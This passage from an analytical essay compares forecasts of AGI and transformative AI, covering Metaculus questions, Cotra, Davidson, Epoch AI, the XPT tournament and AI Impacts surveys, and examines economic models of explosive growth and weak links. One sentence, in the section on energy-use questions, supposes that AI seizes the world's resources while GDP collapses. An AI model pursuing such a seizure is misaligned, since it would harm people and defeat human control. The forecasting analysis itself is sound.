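By August the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with the model for the first time, estimated a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. With his settings, the model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

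### Economic effects and abilities

The table compares the main event in each model with what the calculation tests. For the AI Futures Project, it gives Kokotajlo's median first and Lifland's second.

| Model | Event | What the calculation tests | First median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's PASTA | AI can do all the work that speeds up science and technology | Draws on Cotra's compute estimates | About 2060 | – |
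| Cotra's 2022 update | TAI, by way of automated AI research | A smaller model with shorter horizons than in 2020 | About 2040 | – |
| Davidson | AI can do 100% of cognitive tasks | Effective compute for the hardest tasks | 2040 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Direct Approach | A change like the Industrial Revolution | Whether a judge can identify the AI's writing | 2036 | 2029 |
| GATE | AI can do all tasks, with growth as a further result | Effective compute for full automation | 2034 | – |
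| AI Futures Project | AI can replace a company's programmers | Time horizon, coding uplift or revenue | Late 2029; early 2032 | Mid-2028; mid-2030 |

GATE and Davidson's model both simulate economic growth, but the AGI date in each depends on what AI can do. Cotra and Epoch AI, in its Direct Approach, kept definitions based on AI's effect on the world, but the end point in their calculations is an ability that they expect to cause that effect. PASTA, Davidson's AGI and the AI Futures milestones are defined as abilities, which makes them closer to the Metaculus questions, and TED-AI is as broad as any definition of AGI. But none of them has a fixed list of tests, and Davidson's AGI could consist of many separate systems, which Metaculus's "unified" clause wouldn't allow.

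Updating a model's inputs has often moved its date more than changing its milestone. New inputs moved Davidson's median by about ten years with the definition fixed, while his 20% and 100% thresholds are about three years apart. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly finds that most of the disputed assumptions in Cotra's 2020 report have held up, but that the report's date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The Direct Approach is an exception, because changing the length of the judge's text moves its date about as much as all of Epoch AI's revisions together.

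The forecasts also differ in whether they allow for deliberate delay. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it had not made clear whether it was assuming this, and its forecasters had made different assumptions. Metaculus users forecast when a system will actually pass the tests, so they have to consider laws and voluntary pauses. If governments halted the training of new models for five years, the Metaculus medians would probably move later, but the AI Futures dates could stay the same.

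## Whether passing one test implies passing the other

A system could pass the strong AGI question's tests without meeting the tenfold-growth definition of transformative AI, or meet the definition without passing the tests, because the two differ on many points. A forecaster can therefore, without contradicting herself, expect transformative AI to arrive either before or after a system passes those tests.

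| Feature | Strong AGI question | Tenfold-growth definition |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Two hours for the conversation; short exam and programming questions; no time limit for the model car | As long as the work that drives growth, which can take months |
| Breadth | Four tests, one of them covering 57 academic subjects | Enough of the world's work to raise growth tenfold |
| Reliability | 90% on two benchmarks, a "reliable" Turing pass, one finished car | High enough for employers to profit from using the software |
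| Running cost | No limit | Low enough for profitable use |
| Physical skill | Must build the car, given suitable robotic hardware | None named, though growth may depend on physical work |
| One system or many | One unified system | Any number of programs |
| Public announcement | Required | Not required |
| What counts as success | One demonstration, or a credible statement from the developers | Growth across the whole economy if people used the software wherever profitable |

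Metaculus requires only that some humans could complete each test. A system might therefore pass while lacking a skill that nearly every worker has, such as remembering what a manager asked for last month.

### Passing the tests without speeding up growth

Suppose a system passes all four tests and does an hour's office work for $10, compared with $50 for a person. However, one piece of its work in ten contains a serious mistake, and finding the mistakes means checking every piece. If a person needs 40 minutes to check an hour's work, the check costs $33. Redoing the faulty tenth adds $5 on average. The total is $48, so the employer saves only $2, even though 90% accuracy is the Metaculus pass mark on both benchmarks.

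The effect is the same if the system costs more to run than the worker's wage. The strong question would resolve in both situations, because its criteria don't include cost and a single finished car satisfies the assembly requirement. The system would not be transformative under Cotra's definition, because using it wherever it was profitable would barely change the growth rate.

This might not last, because computing keeps getting cheaper. The first case is therefore mainly a reason to expect a delay between the two events.

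### Speeding up growth without passing the tests

Suppose several companies each sell a specialised program. One designs drugs, another designs chips, a third runs warehouse robots, and others do office work. Using them all wherever profitable would raise world growth to 20% a year, so together they meet the tenfold-growth definition. None of the robots can handle small screws, and no single program can do everything on the Metaculus list, so the strong question stays open.

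Secrecy could have the same result if a company trained one system that could do all of this and used it only for its own research. Cotra's definition would count the system from the day it existed, because the definition depends on what would happen if people used the system widely. Metaculus asks when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the strong question would remain open until the company announced the system.

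It may be hard to reach tenfold growth without good robots. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that automating all remote jobs would raise output significantly but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own, because most jobs involve physical work. Cotra believed a virtual professional would be enough. If she was wrong, a transformative set of programs would need capable robots, and an economy with such robots could probably produce one that builds a model car. Somebody would still have to combine the required abilities in one system and test it.

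Neither definition implies the other, since each of these cases satisfies one and fails the other. The second case seems less likely to last, because an economy growing at 20% a year would have plenty of resources to build a system that passes the tests. Nothing comparable guarantees that a system that passes them will soon transform the economy.

### Short tests and long jobs

In an online discussion of the Metaculus dates, David Mathers objected that the tasks in both AGI questions are quite short, so an AI system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most knowledge workers because it couldn't manage long-running tasks. He also doubted that success on exam questions and Turing tests is much evidence of competence at even short tasks in real jobs. In his view, someone who thinks automating knowledge work is far away could still reasonably expect both questions to resolve within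 a few years.

An accountant preparing a company's yearly accounts may need to remember in week six what the client said in week one, and notice that a new invoice contradicts it. A two-hour conversation can't test this. The model car is a partial exception to Mathers's objection, because building it takes many steps and an early mistake can ruin later ones. But the builder has complete instructions, whereas much office work consists of deciding what to do next.

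Mathers thought the questions could also resolve too late. A system that automated all knowledge work but couldn't control a robot would still be quite transformative, yet it wouldn't resolve the strong question. He also suspected that some Metaculus users forecast their own idea of AGI instead of the written criteria. If many do, the published median isn't really a forecast of the four tests, and analyzing the wording can't fully explain it.

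Some people have bet on a similar criticism in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which gave a 76% probability that it would be absurd to call the system that resolves the question "AGI". The market's creator suggested judging this by whether the system had any fundamental limitation that would stop it from, for example, running a company or developing new medicines. The 76% is weak evidence because the market had attracted very little play money and its creator decides the outcome.

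People defend fixed tests because they can be checked. Observers may disagree for years about whether an AI system "could replace knowledge workers", and a forecasting site can't score forecasters until the question has an answer. The tenfold-growth definition is even harder to check, because it concerns what would happen if people used the software more widely than they do.

This justifies a fixed list, but not such short tasks. A question could require an AI system to hold a remote accounting job for three months and satisfy the same auditors as a human accountant. That test would be slower and more expensive to run than MMLU, but the result would be just as easy to check, and a pass would be much better evidence of whether AI can replace workers.

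### Three events with different dates

A forecast about advanced AI may refer to any of these events:

1. Somebody shows that an AI system has a capability.
2. Economic growth would rise sharply if people used that capability wherever it was profitable.
3. Official statistics show that growth has risen.

Forecasts on the strong AGI question give a date for a version of the first event, and forecasts using Cotra's definition give a date for the second. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, concerns the third, because it measures growth by output figures from statistical agencies. Someone could expect the first event in 2030, the second in 2034 and the third in 2042 without contradiction. The second can also come before the first if specialised programs are enough for growth but can't pass the tests.

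Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* makes a similar distinction for jobs. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. The "diffusion gap" is the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs. The post gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

The ten-year estimate starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it became invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far, and it might also do much of the work of introducing itself, such as connecting to a company's systems and training the staff, which would otherwise require an IT department. The post gives regulation as the main reason the gap could be longer.

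### Why automation might cause explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year. His argument starts from the fact that growth accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. His full report for Open Philanthropy explains this by a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again.

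The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output no longer produced extra workers, and since about 1900 output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI can do people's work, however, companies can again use extra output to add labor, by buying computers to run the AI. Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

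Erdil and Besiroglu express the loop as an equation in which output depends on technology, A, and a stock of machines, K, that includes AI workers:

output = A × K^β

If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Some of the AI workers also do research, which improves technology, A. Ideas get harder to find, and estimates for the US economy imply that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by a factor of only 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Even so, doubling everything multiplies output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The economy can then more than double its machines in the next round, so growth keeps accelerating. This happens as long as β is above 0.68, so growth can accelerate even if some inputs, such as land, are fixed.

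Their second argument needs no new technology, only cheap AI workers. In a simple model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost at about $15,000 too. They assumed that an AI worker needs 10^15 FLOP per second, which the researcher Joseph Carlsmith had given in 2020 as his best guess for the human brain.

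The answer depends heavily on how much computation AI workers need. Cotra's transformative model uses about 10^16 FLOP per second, which would cost $150,000 at the same prices. In this growth model, growth is proportional to the cost raised to the power −0.7, so a tenfold increase in cost cuts growth from 30% to about 6%. An AI with the same abilities would then not meet the tenfold-growth definition. If hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, bringing growth back to 30%.

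The cost estimate is optimistic because it leaves out robots and its formula assumes that chips lose little of their value each year, although Erdil and Besiroglu's price calculation assumes they run for only three years. If chips and other capital lost 30% of their value a year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but Western countries generally haven't. The estimate could be pessimistic in other ways, since AI software might become more efficient than the brain and the model doesn't include faster research.

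Erdil and Besiroglu thought widespread automation and explosive growth were about as likely as not to both happen by 2100. They warned against high confidence in this, because it means applying the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### Weak links

Many economists expect much less, because an economy can't make full use of a plentiful input while another is scarce. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of such "weak links".

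A firm that designs and builds houses shows how this works. Let D be the amount of design work it does and B the amount of building work, and suppose that

houses = 1 ÷ (1/D + 1/B)

With D = 2 and B = 2, the firm produces one house. If AI increases design work tenfold, to 20, the firm produces 1.8 houses. Unlimited design work would raise this only to two, because the number of builders is unchanged. If all the designers then retrained as builders, B would rise to 4 and the firm would produce four houses.

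In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) applied this idea to American economic history. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Most productivity growth came from automating more tasks. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

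Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. Even then, the explosion happens only when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

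Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). That would more than meet a definition based on threefold growth, but it would not meet Cotra's. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by that date, and disagrees with Jones mainly about how soon automation will happen and how much the remaining tasks will limit growth.

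Erdil and Besiroglu also allow for bottlenecks in their third argument, where AI does some tasks almost without limit and people move to the rest, like the designers who became builders. If people still do a fraction f of all tasks, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly tasks substitute for one another. The table uses ρ = −1, as in the house-building formula. The last column shows the longest the increase could take and still average 30% growth a year.

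| Tasks that people still do | Increase in output | Longest time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 5 years |
| 25% | 16 times | 11 years |
| 10% | 100 times | 18 years |

On these figures, explosive growth doesn't require AI to do everything. But the same increase in output would not be explosive if it were spread over 50 years. The formula also assumes that AI work is almost unlimited. When Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, all the world's computing hardware could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. They considered this the least robust of their three arguments.

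Much of the dispute is therefore about how many tasks will remain for people, how easily workers can move to them, and how many years the change will take. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes the disagreement mainly to how seriously economists take weak links.

### Slow diffusion

Weak links and slow diffusion both reduce measured growth, but only weak links can keep AI from meeting the tenfold-growth definition. If people must still do some essential tasks, growth may stay low even when everybody uses AI wherever it is profitable, and in that case the AI isn't transformative yet. Slow adoption of profitable software delays only the growth statistics, because the definition already assumes that the software is used wherever it is profitable.

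Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", also expect it to spread slowly. Because of their view, Astral Codex Ten leaves some probability that AGI itself will arrive after 2045.

Governments could slow adoption further, for example by requiring human supervision of AI in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu judged regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to allow AI. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. People smuggled both out from the 1780s, and England had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This is one example from a time when governments were far less able to monitor trade, so it supports their judgment only modestly.

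### What forecasters expect from very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, separates forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting) and 401 members of the American public.

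Participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The rapid scenario therefore requires much more than passing the Metaculus tests.

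Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of yearly US growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario happens. The last column shows the growth rate that the typical forecaster in each group gave a 10% chance of exceeding.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid | 2045–2049, rapid, 10% chance of more |
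|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Even the AI experts' figure of 9.3% is less than half of 20%, the lower end of Cotra's definition. The economists' 3.5% is below the United States' average of about 4.1% from 1951 to 1973. Some individual AI experts, though, forecast growth well above 10%.

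The economists disagreed much more about the effects of AI than about its abilities. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16% of the total variance in their forecasts for 2025–2029, while disagreement about AI progress made up 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16% may be disagreement about abilities, because two people could imagine different systems when they read the same scenario. But if the result is roughly right, agreeing on when AI will reach a given level of ability would settle little of their disagreement about growth.

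Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have drawn answers towards those rates. The rapid scenario may also be milder than what some people at AI companies expect. Only a small share of the 4,866 experts they invited took part.

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. This doesn't count against AI meeting the tenfold-growth definition. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, which do count against it because they would limit growth even if every employer wanted AI.

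Slow adoption probably can't explain the whole result. The forecasts for 2045–2049 cover a period 15 to 19 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks, nearly as long as the personal computer took to reach most jobs. If forecasters expected full use of AI to raise growth to 20% or more, their forecasts for those years should include much of that increase. Most of them probably doubt that AI of this kind would meet Cotra's definition, even if it were cheap and reliable.

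## What forecasters say when asked about several definitions

Metaculus users also forecast transformative AI and explosive economic growth. The table gives the site's medians in late February 2026, which show how far apart one community expects events to occur that many people group together as "advanced AI".

| Event | Median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system meets the weak AGI question's criteria | February 2028 | 1,700–1,800 |
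| One AI system meets the strong AGI question's criteria | April 2033 | 1,800–1,900 |
| Transformative AI | May 2040 | 169 |
| World GDP exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year | October 2059 | 114 |

World GDP is the same as GWP, and the threshold in the last row is the one Erdil and Besiroglu used for explosive growth. The figures for transformative AI and GDP come from *Transformative AI Date*, Longterm Wiki's saved copy of a Metaculus page. Longterm Wiki also saved the forecast for strong AGI.

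Barnett and another user, will_aldred, wrote Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023). Longterm Wiki summarises the event as AI that could compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years, though Metaculus administrators wouldn't use that summary to resolve the question. The summary resembles Karnofsky's definition of PASTA, which doesn't include a growth rate. The median dates for transformative AI and 30% growth are 19 years apart, which also suggests that forecasters don't equate the two.

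The medians don't all come from the same people. The AGI questions have more than ten times as many forecasters as the other two, and people who forecast world GDP may think differently about AI from people who only answer the popular questions. Some of the gap between the rows could therefore come from differences between the forecasters.

In small groups, a few people can also move the median a long way. The transformative AI median was June 2037 in mid-2025, May 2042 that autumn and May 2040 in February 2026. The median on Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) moved from January 2055 to October 2059 between autumn and February. Both medians came from 114 forecasters, so the change probably came from existing forecasters revising their views. The gap between the transformative AI and 30% growth medians grew from less than 13 years to more than 19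 over the same period, although neither definition had changed.

Different groups of forecasters can disagree widely even about the same event. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that gross world product will not exceed 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning, which leaves a 15% chance of explosive growth. Forecasters on the larger GDP question put the chance at 25% by August 2038 and 50% by October 2059, or about 30% by 2043 if the probability rises evenly between those dates. Traders in a small play-money market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, put it at 45%. The forecasts therefore range from 15% to 45%, though they may date from different months.

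### Why the delay from AGI to growth looks so short

When Metaculus users directly forecast the wait between the invention of AGI and its effect on the economy, they give a much shorter time than the 26-plus years between the medians for strong AGI and 30% growth. On Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, the median in February 2026 was 4.07 years, from 66 forecasters. The wait ends when world GDP rises 25% above its level in every earlier year.

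The user nostramus wrote this question and quoted Cotra's tenfold-growth definition as background. The quotation includes her reason for choosing a factor of ten, which is that world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, during the Industrial Revolution. A threshold of 25% is in the middle of the 20–30% that Cotra expected from another tenfold acceleration.

The quartiles were −1.2 years and 16.4 years. A negative delay means that growth comes first, so the forecasters gave a 25% chance that world GDP will jump by a quarter at least 1.2 years before a single system passes all the strong question's tests. This could happen if specialised programs transformed the economy before anyone built a robot that could assemble the model Ferrari.

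The median delay is so short because the question is conditional on both events happening. The forecast excludes futures in which AGI arrives but growth never reaches 25%, rather than counting them as very long delays.

Barnett's question about the chance of growth covers some of these missing futures. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters estimate the probability that world GDP grows by 30% or more in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. The community forecast for such explosive growth was 59% around the end of 2024 and 58% in October 2025.

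Combining the two forecasts gives a rough date for explosive growth:

chance of 30% growth by year T = 0.59 × chance of AGI by year T − 4

For the chance of growth to reach 50%, the chance of AGI must reach 0.50 ÷ 0.59, or about 85%. The growth median therefore depends on the date by which forecasters think AGI is 85% likely to have arrived, which is much later than the AGI median.

The table gives an example of this. The 50% figure for AGI is the February 2026 median, and the 75% figure is the upper quartile from October 2025, when the median was almost the same. The 85% and 90% figures are invented.

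| Year | Chance of AGI by then | Four years later | Chance of 30% growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 50% | 2037 | 30% |
| 2045 | 75% | 2049 | 44% |
| 2055 | 85% | 2059 | 50% |
| 2065 | 90% | 2069 | 53% |

In this example, if explosive growth were certain to follow four years after AGI, its median date would be 2037. With a 59% chance that it follows, the median is 2059. Of the 26 years between the medians for AGI and explosive growth, four come from the delay and 22 from doubt about whether AGI will cause such growth at all.

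The invented figures make the result match the published median of 2059, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The first row is a better test because it uses only published forecasts. It gives a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2037, while Metaculus forecasters gave 25% by August 2038. These figures are close enough to suggest that forecasters on the separate questions hold roughly compatible views.

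The calculation leaves out explosive growth that begins more than 15 years after AGI. About a quarter of the probability in the delay forecast is beyond 16 years, so if explosive growth has a 59% chance of starting within 15 years, it has perhaps an 80% chance of starting eventually. Including those later cases would make the combined date several years earlier. The date would also be earlier if something other than AGI could cause explosive growth.

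The result is very sensitive to the 59% figure. At 70%, the chance of AGI would only need to reach 71%, and the median date for explosive growth would fall in the late 2040s. In October 2024, the median answer to Barnett's question was 57%, but the mean was only 51.7%. Using the mean, the chance of AGI would have to reach 97%, which could take until the next century. With any figure below 50%, explosive growth would have no median date, however soon AGI arrived.

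Judging by the growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, many economists put the probability of 30% growth far below 50%. Such an economist could accept every Metaculus date for AGI without expecting 30% growth by any date.

### The same questions in 2022

Metaculus' *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in an essay contest on AI progress, did a similar calculation using earlier forecasts on the same questions. Its figures are from 28 February 2022, almost exactly four years before those in the first table.

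| Forecast | February 2022 | Latest figure up to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI, median | 2055 | April 2033 |
| 30% growth, median | 2127 | October 2059 |
| Gap between those medians | 72 years | 26 years |
| Chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 67% | 58% |
| Delay from AGI to 25% growth, median | 3.6 years | 4.07 years |

Given a 67% chance that explosive growth would follow AGI, the chance of AGI had to reach 75% for the chance of explosive growth to reach 50%. Forecasters gave AGI a 75% chance by 2090. The essay added the full 15 years allowed by the growth question to get 2105, 22 years before the published median of 2127. Adding the median delay of 3.6 years instead gives about 2094, which widens the gap.

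The forecasters seem to have been more sceptical when they forecast growth directly. They gave a 70% chance that the highest yearly growth before 2100 would be below 30%, which leaves a 30% chance of explosive growth this century. The essay suggests several reasons for doubt, including that AGI might be too expensive to copy widely or might cause a disaster that damages the economy.

Between 2022 and 2026, the gap between the AGI and growth medians shrank by 46 years, mostly because the AGI forecast changed. Its upper quartile was 35 years after its median in 2022, but only 12 years after by October 2025. The date by which forecasters are highly confident AGI will have arrived is now much closer to the median, which brings the growth date closer too. The delay and the chance of growth can't explain the smaller gap, since both changed slightly in the direction that would widen it. Readers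 therefore can't convert a forecast from one definition to another by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

The exact growth threshold seems to matter much less. In 2022 Metaculus users also forecast when world growth would average 6% and 10% over a decade. They expected 10% at around the same time as the first year of 30% growth, and 6% only a little earlier. The essay interprets this as a forecast of a sudden jump in growth. Four years of 30% growth would lift a decade's average above 10% even if the economy didn't grow in the other six.

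More recent forecasts fit this pattern. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 43% chance that world output would double within a four-year period before 2050, which requires growth to average 19% a year. The GDP question implied about the same chance of a single year of 30% growth by 2050, if its probability rose evenly between the lower quartile and the median. Someone who expects a sudden jump in growth would give almost the same date if "tenfold" were replaced with a somewhat lower threshold.

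Forecasters gave later dates for other measures of economic change. In 2022 the median date for US labour force participation falling below 10% was 2224, almost a century after the median for explosive growth. Barnett also wrote a question on when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year. A transformation in which AI seizes the world's resources and GDP collapses could meet this condition. In autumn 2025 the median from 40 forecasters was August 2073, compared with January 2055 for the GDP question. One possible reason is that the value of economic output could grow faster than energy use.

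### Superforecasters on tests, labour and growth

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a closer comparison, because a single group considered several definitions. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers offered incentives for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

The tournament's "advanced AI" question has requirements similar to those on the two Metaculus lists. A single system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level APPS problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar considers this harder than the weak Metaculus list and easier than the strong one. Unlike the strong list, the tournament question includes the Atari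 game and leaves out the model car.

A follow-up survey after the tournament used two further definitions. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that causes a comparably profound transformation. Transformative AI meant any scenario in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. This growth threshold is lower than Cotra's 20–30%, but the growth must actually occur.

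| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI that can replace human labour, chance by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Growth above 15% in some year, chance by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

The superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance that a system would pass the tests by 2070, but only a 13% chance of AI that could replace human labour by then. The experts gave at least a 50% chance that a system would pass the tests by 2046, but only a 25% chance of labour-replacing AI by 2070. Changes in who took part don't explain this difference. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey had also forecast that a system would pass the tests in 2060, and the experts who answered it had forecast 2046.

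Both groups evidently thought a system could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing workers. Mathers raised the same doubt about the Metaculus lists, and here it leads to large differences between forecasts by the same people.

Forecasts also depend heavily on who is asked. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. If the tournament's list falls between the two in difficulty, Metaculus users would have dated it between 2028 and 2040, at least 20 years earlier than the superforecasters did.

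The superforecasters and experts also disagreed about what would follow from AGI. Assuming that growth above 15% requires AI that can replace human labour, the chance of such growth by 2070 if that AI arrives by then is about 29% based on the superforecasters' medians (3.8 ÷ 13) and 64% based on the experts' (16 ÷ 25). Dividing one group median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals thought, but the gap suggests that the two groups would have disagreed about growth even if they had agreed on when AGI would arrive.

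The follow-up survey is less reliable than the tournament. Respondents had no incentive to be accurate and did not discuss their answers. They took the survey between November 2022 and February 2023, some before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and some after. Only 23 AI experts took the survey, and nine answered the tournament's question about the tests.

Some answers were also contradictory, since an event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100. The superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3.8% chance by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100, and the AI experts gave 15% and 5%. If the same people answered both questions, at least some of them must have contradicted themselves, because consistent individual answers would have produced consistent group medians.

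These errors are small compared with the drop from at least 50% for the tests to 13% for AGI, but they matter much more for the growth figures. Among the AI experts, the contradiction is ten percentage points, twice the difference between their forecasts for AGI and growth by 2070.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic staff and the American public. It reported that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was similarly strong.

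Anthropic's staff and the public therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, whereas the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey disagreed mainly about its effects. The two surveys are compatible because Sacher and colleagues asked about unemployment, and people can agree about jobs while disagreeing about growth. The staff also work for a company that sells AI, which may influence their expectations, or the job may have attracted optimists.

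Many members of the public also seem to think a Nobel-level discovery is easier for AI than their own work. A single discovery can be enough to show the ability, while doing 80% of somebody's job requires many different skills. The choice of wording changes the answers a lot here, even though both events have the same deadline.

### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The surveys use two definitions of human-level performance. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that every occupation is fully automatable.

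The 2023 figures in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers to that survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
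|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Forecasting a later date for occupations than for tasks is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do everything an accountant does, better and more cheaply, they can do the accountant's job. Machines that outperform people at every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

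The forecast is for when occupations become automatable, not when employers replace the people in them, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap. According to Portfolio, the survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large but thinks differences in definitions and question wording may contribute. Researchers who read "occupation" may think of the job hardest to automate, such as surgery, while those who read "task" may think of short, separate pieces of work.

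AI Impacts reported that the two wordings in its 2023 survey "got very different answers", as in its earlier surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that different wording can substantially change the results of expert surveys.

The method of combining answers also adds uncertainty. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a curve to each set before merging the curves into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. A date of 2098 probably depends more on the shape of those curves than a date in the 2040s does.

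Between the two surveys, the date for all tasks moved five years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 18 years earlier. From 2022 to 2026, the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved 22 years earlier and the forecast for explosive growth moved 68 years earlier. In both cases, the later date moved more than three times as far as the earlier one. One would expect this if people base the later date on the tail of their AGI forecast, but the gap in the surveys is unexplained, so it is risky to infer much from the similarity.

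The newest survey also has a limited sample. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

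Even so, both dates come from the same survey of AI researchers, and the later date is for the event that should logically come no later than the other. A gap of several decades between the dates forecast under two definitions therefore does not by itself show that forecasters have a clear reason to think the events are that far apart.

### Whether forecasters read the criteria

The 2022 forecasts seem to support Mathers's suspicion that some Metaculus users ignore the criteria and forecast their own idea of AGI. The median forecast for weak AGI was 2042, and on two other questions the median forecasts for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence were 6 months and 14 months. Together, these forecasts imply superintelligence in about 2043, twelve years before the strong AGI median of 2055.

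That order makes little sense, because a superintelligence under the six-month question must be able to do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, which would include building a model car from instructions. The Metaculus essay calls the forecasts inconsistent and credits another contestant, Marius Hobbhahn, with noticing this.

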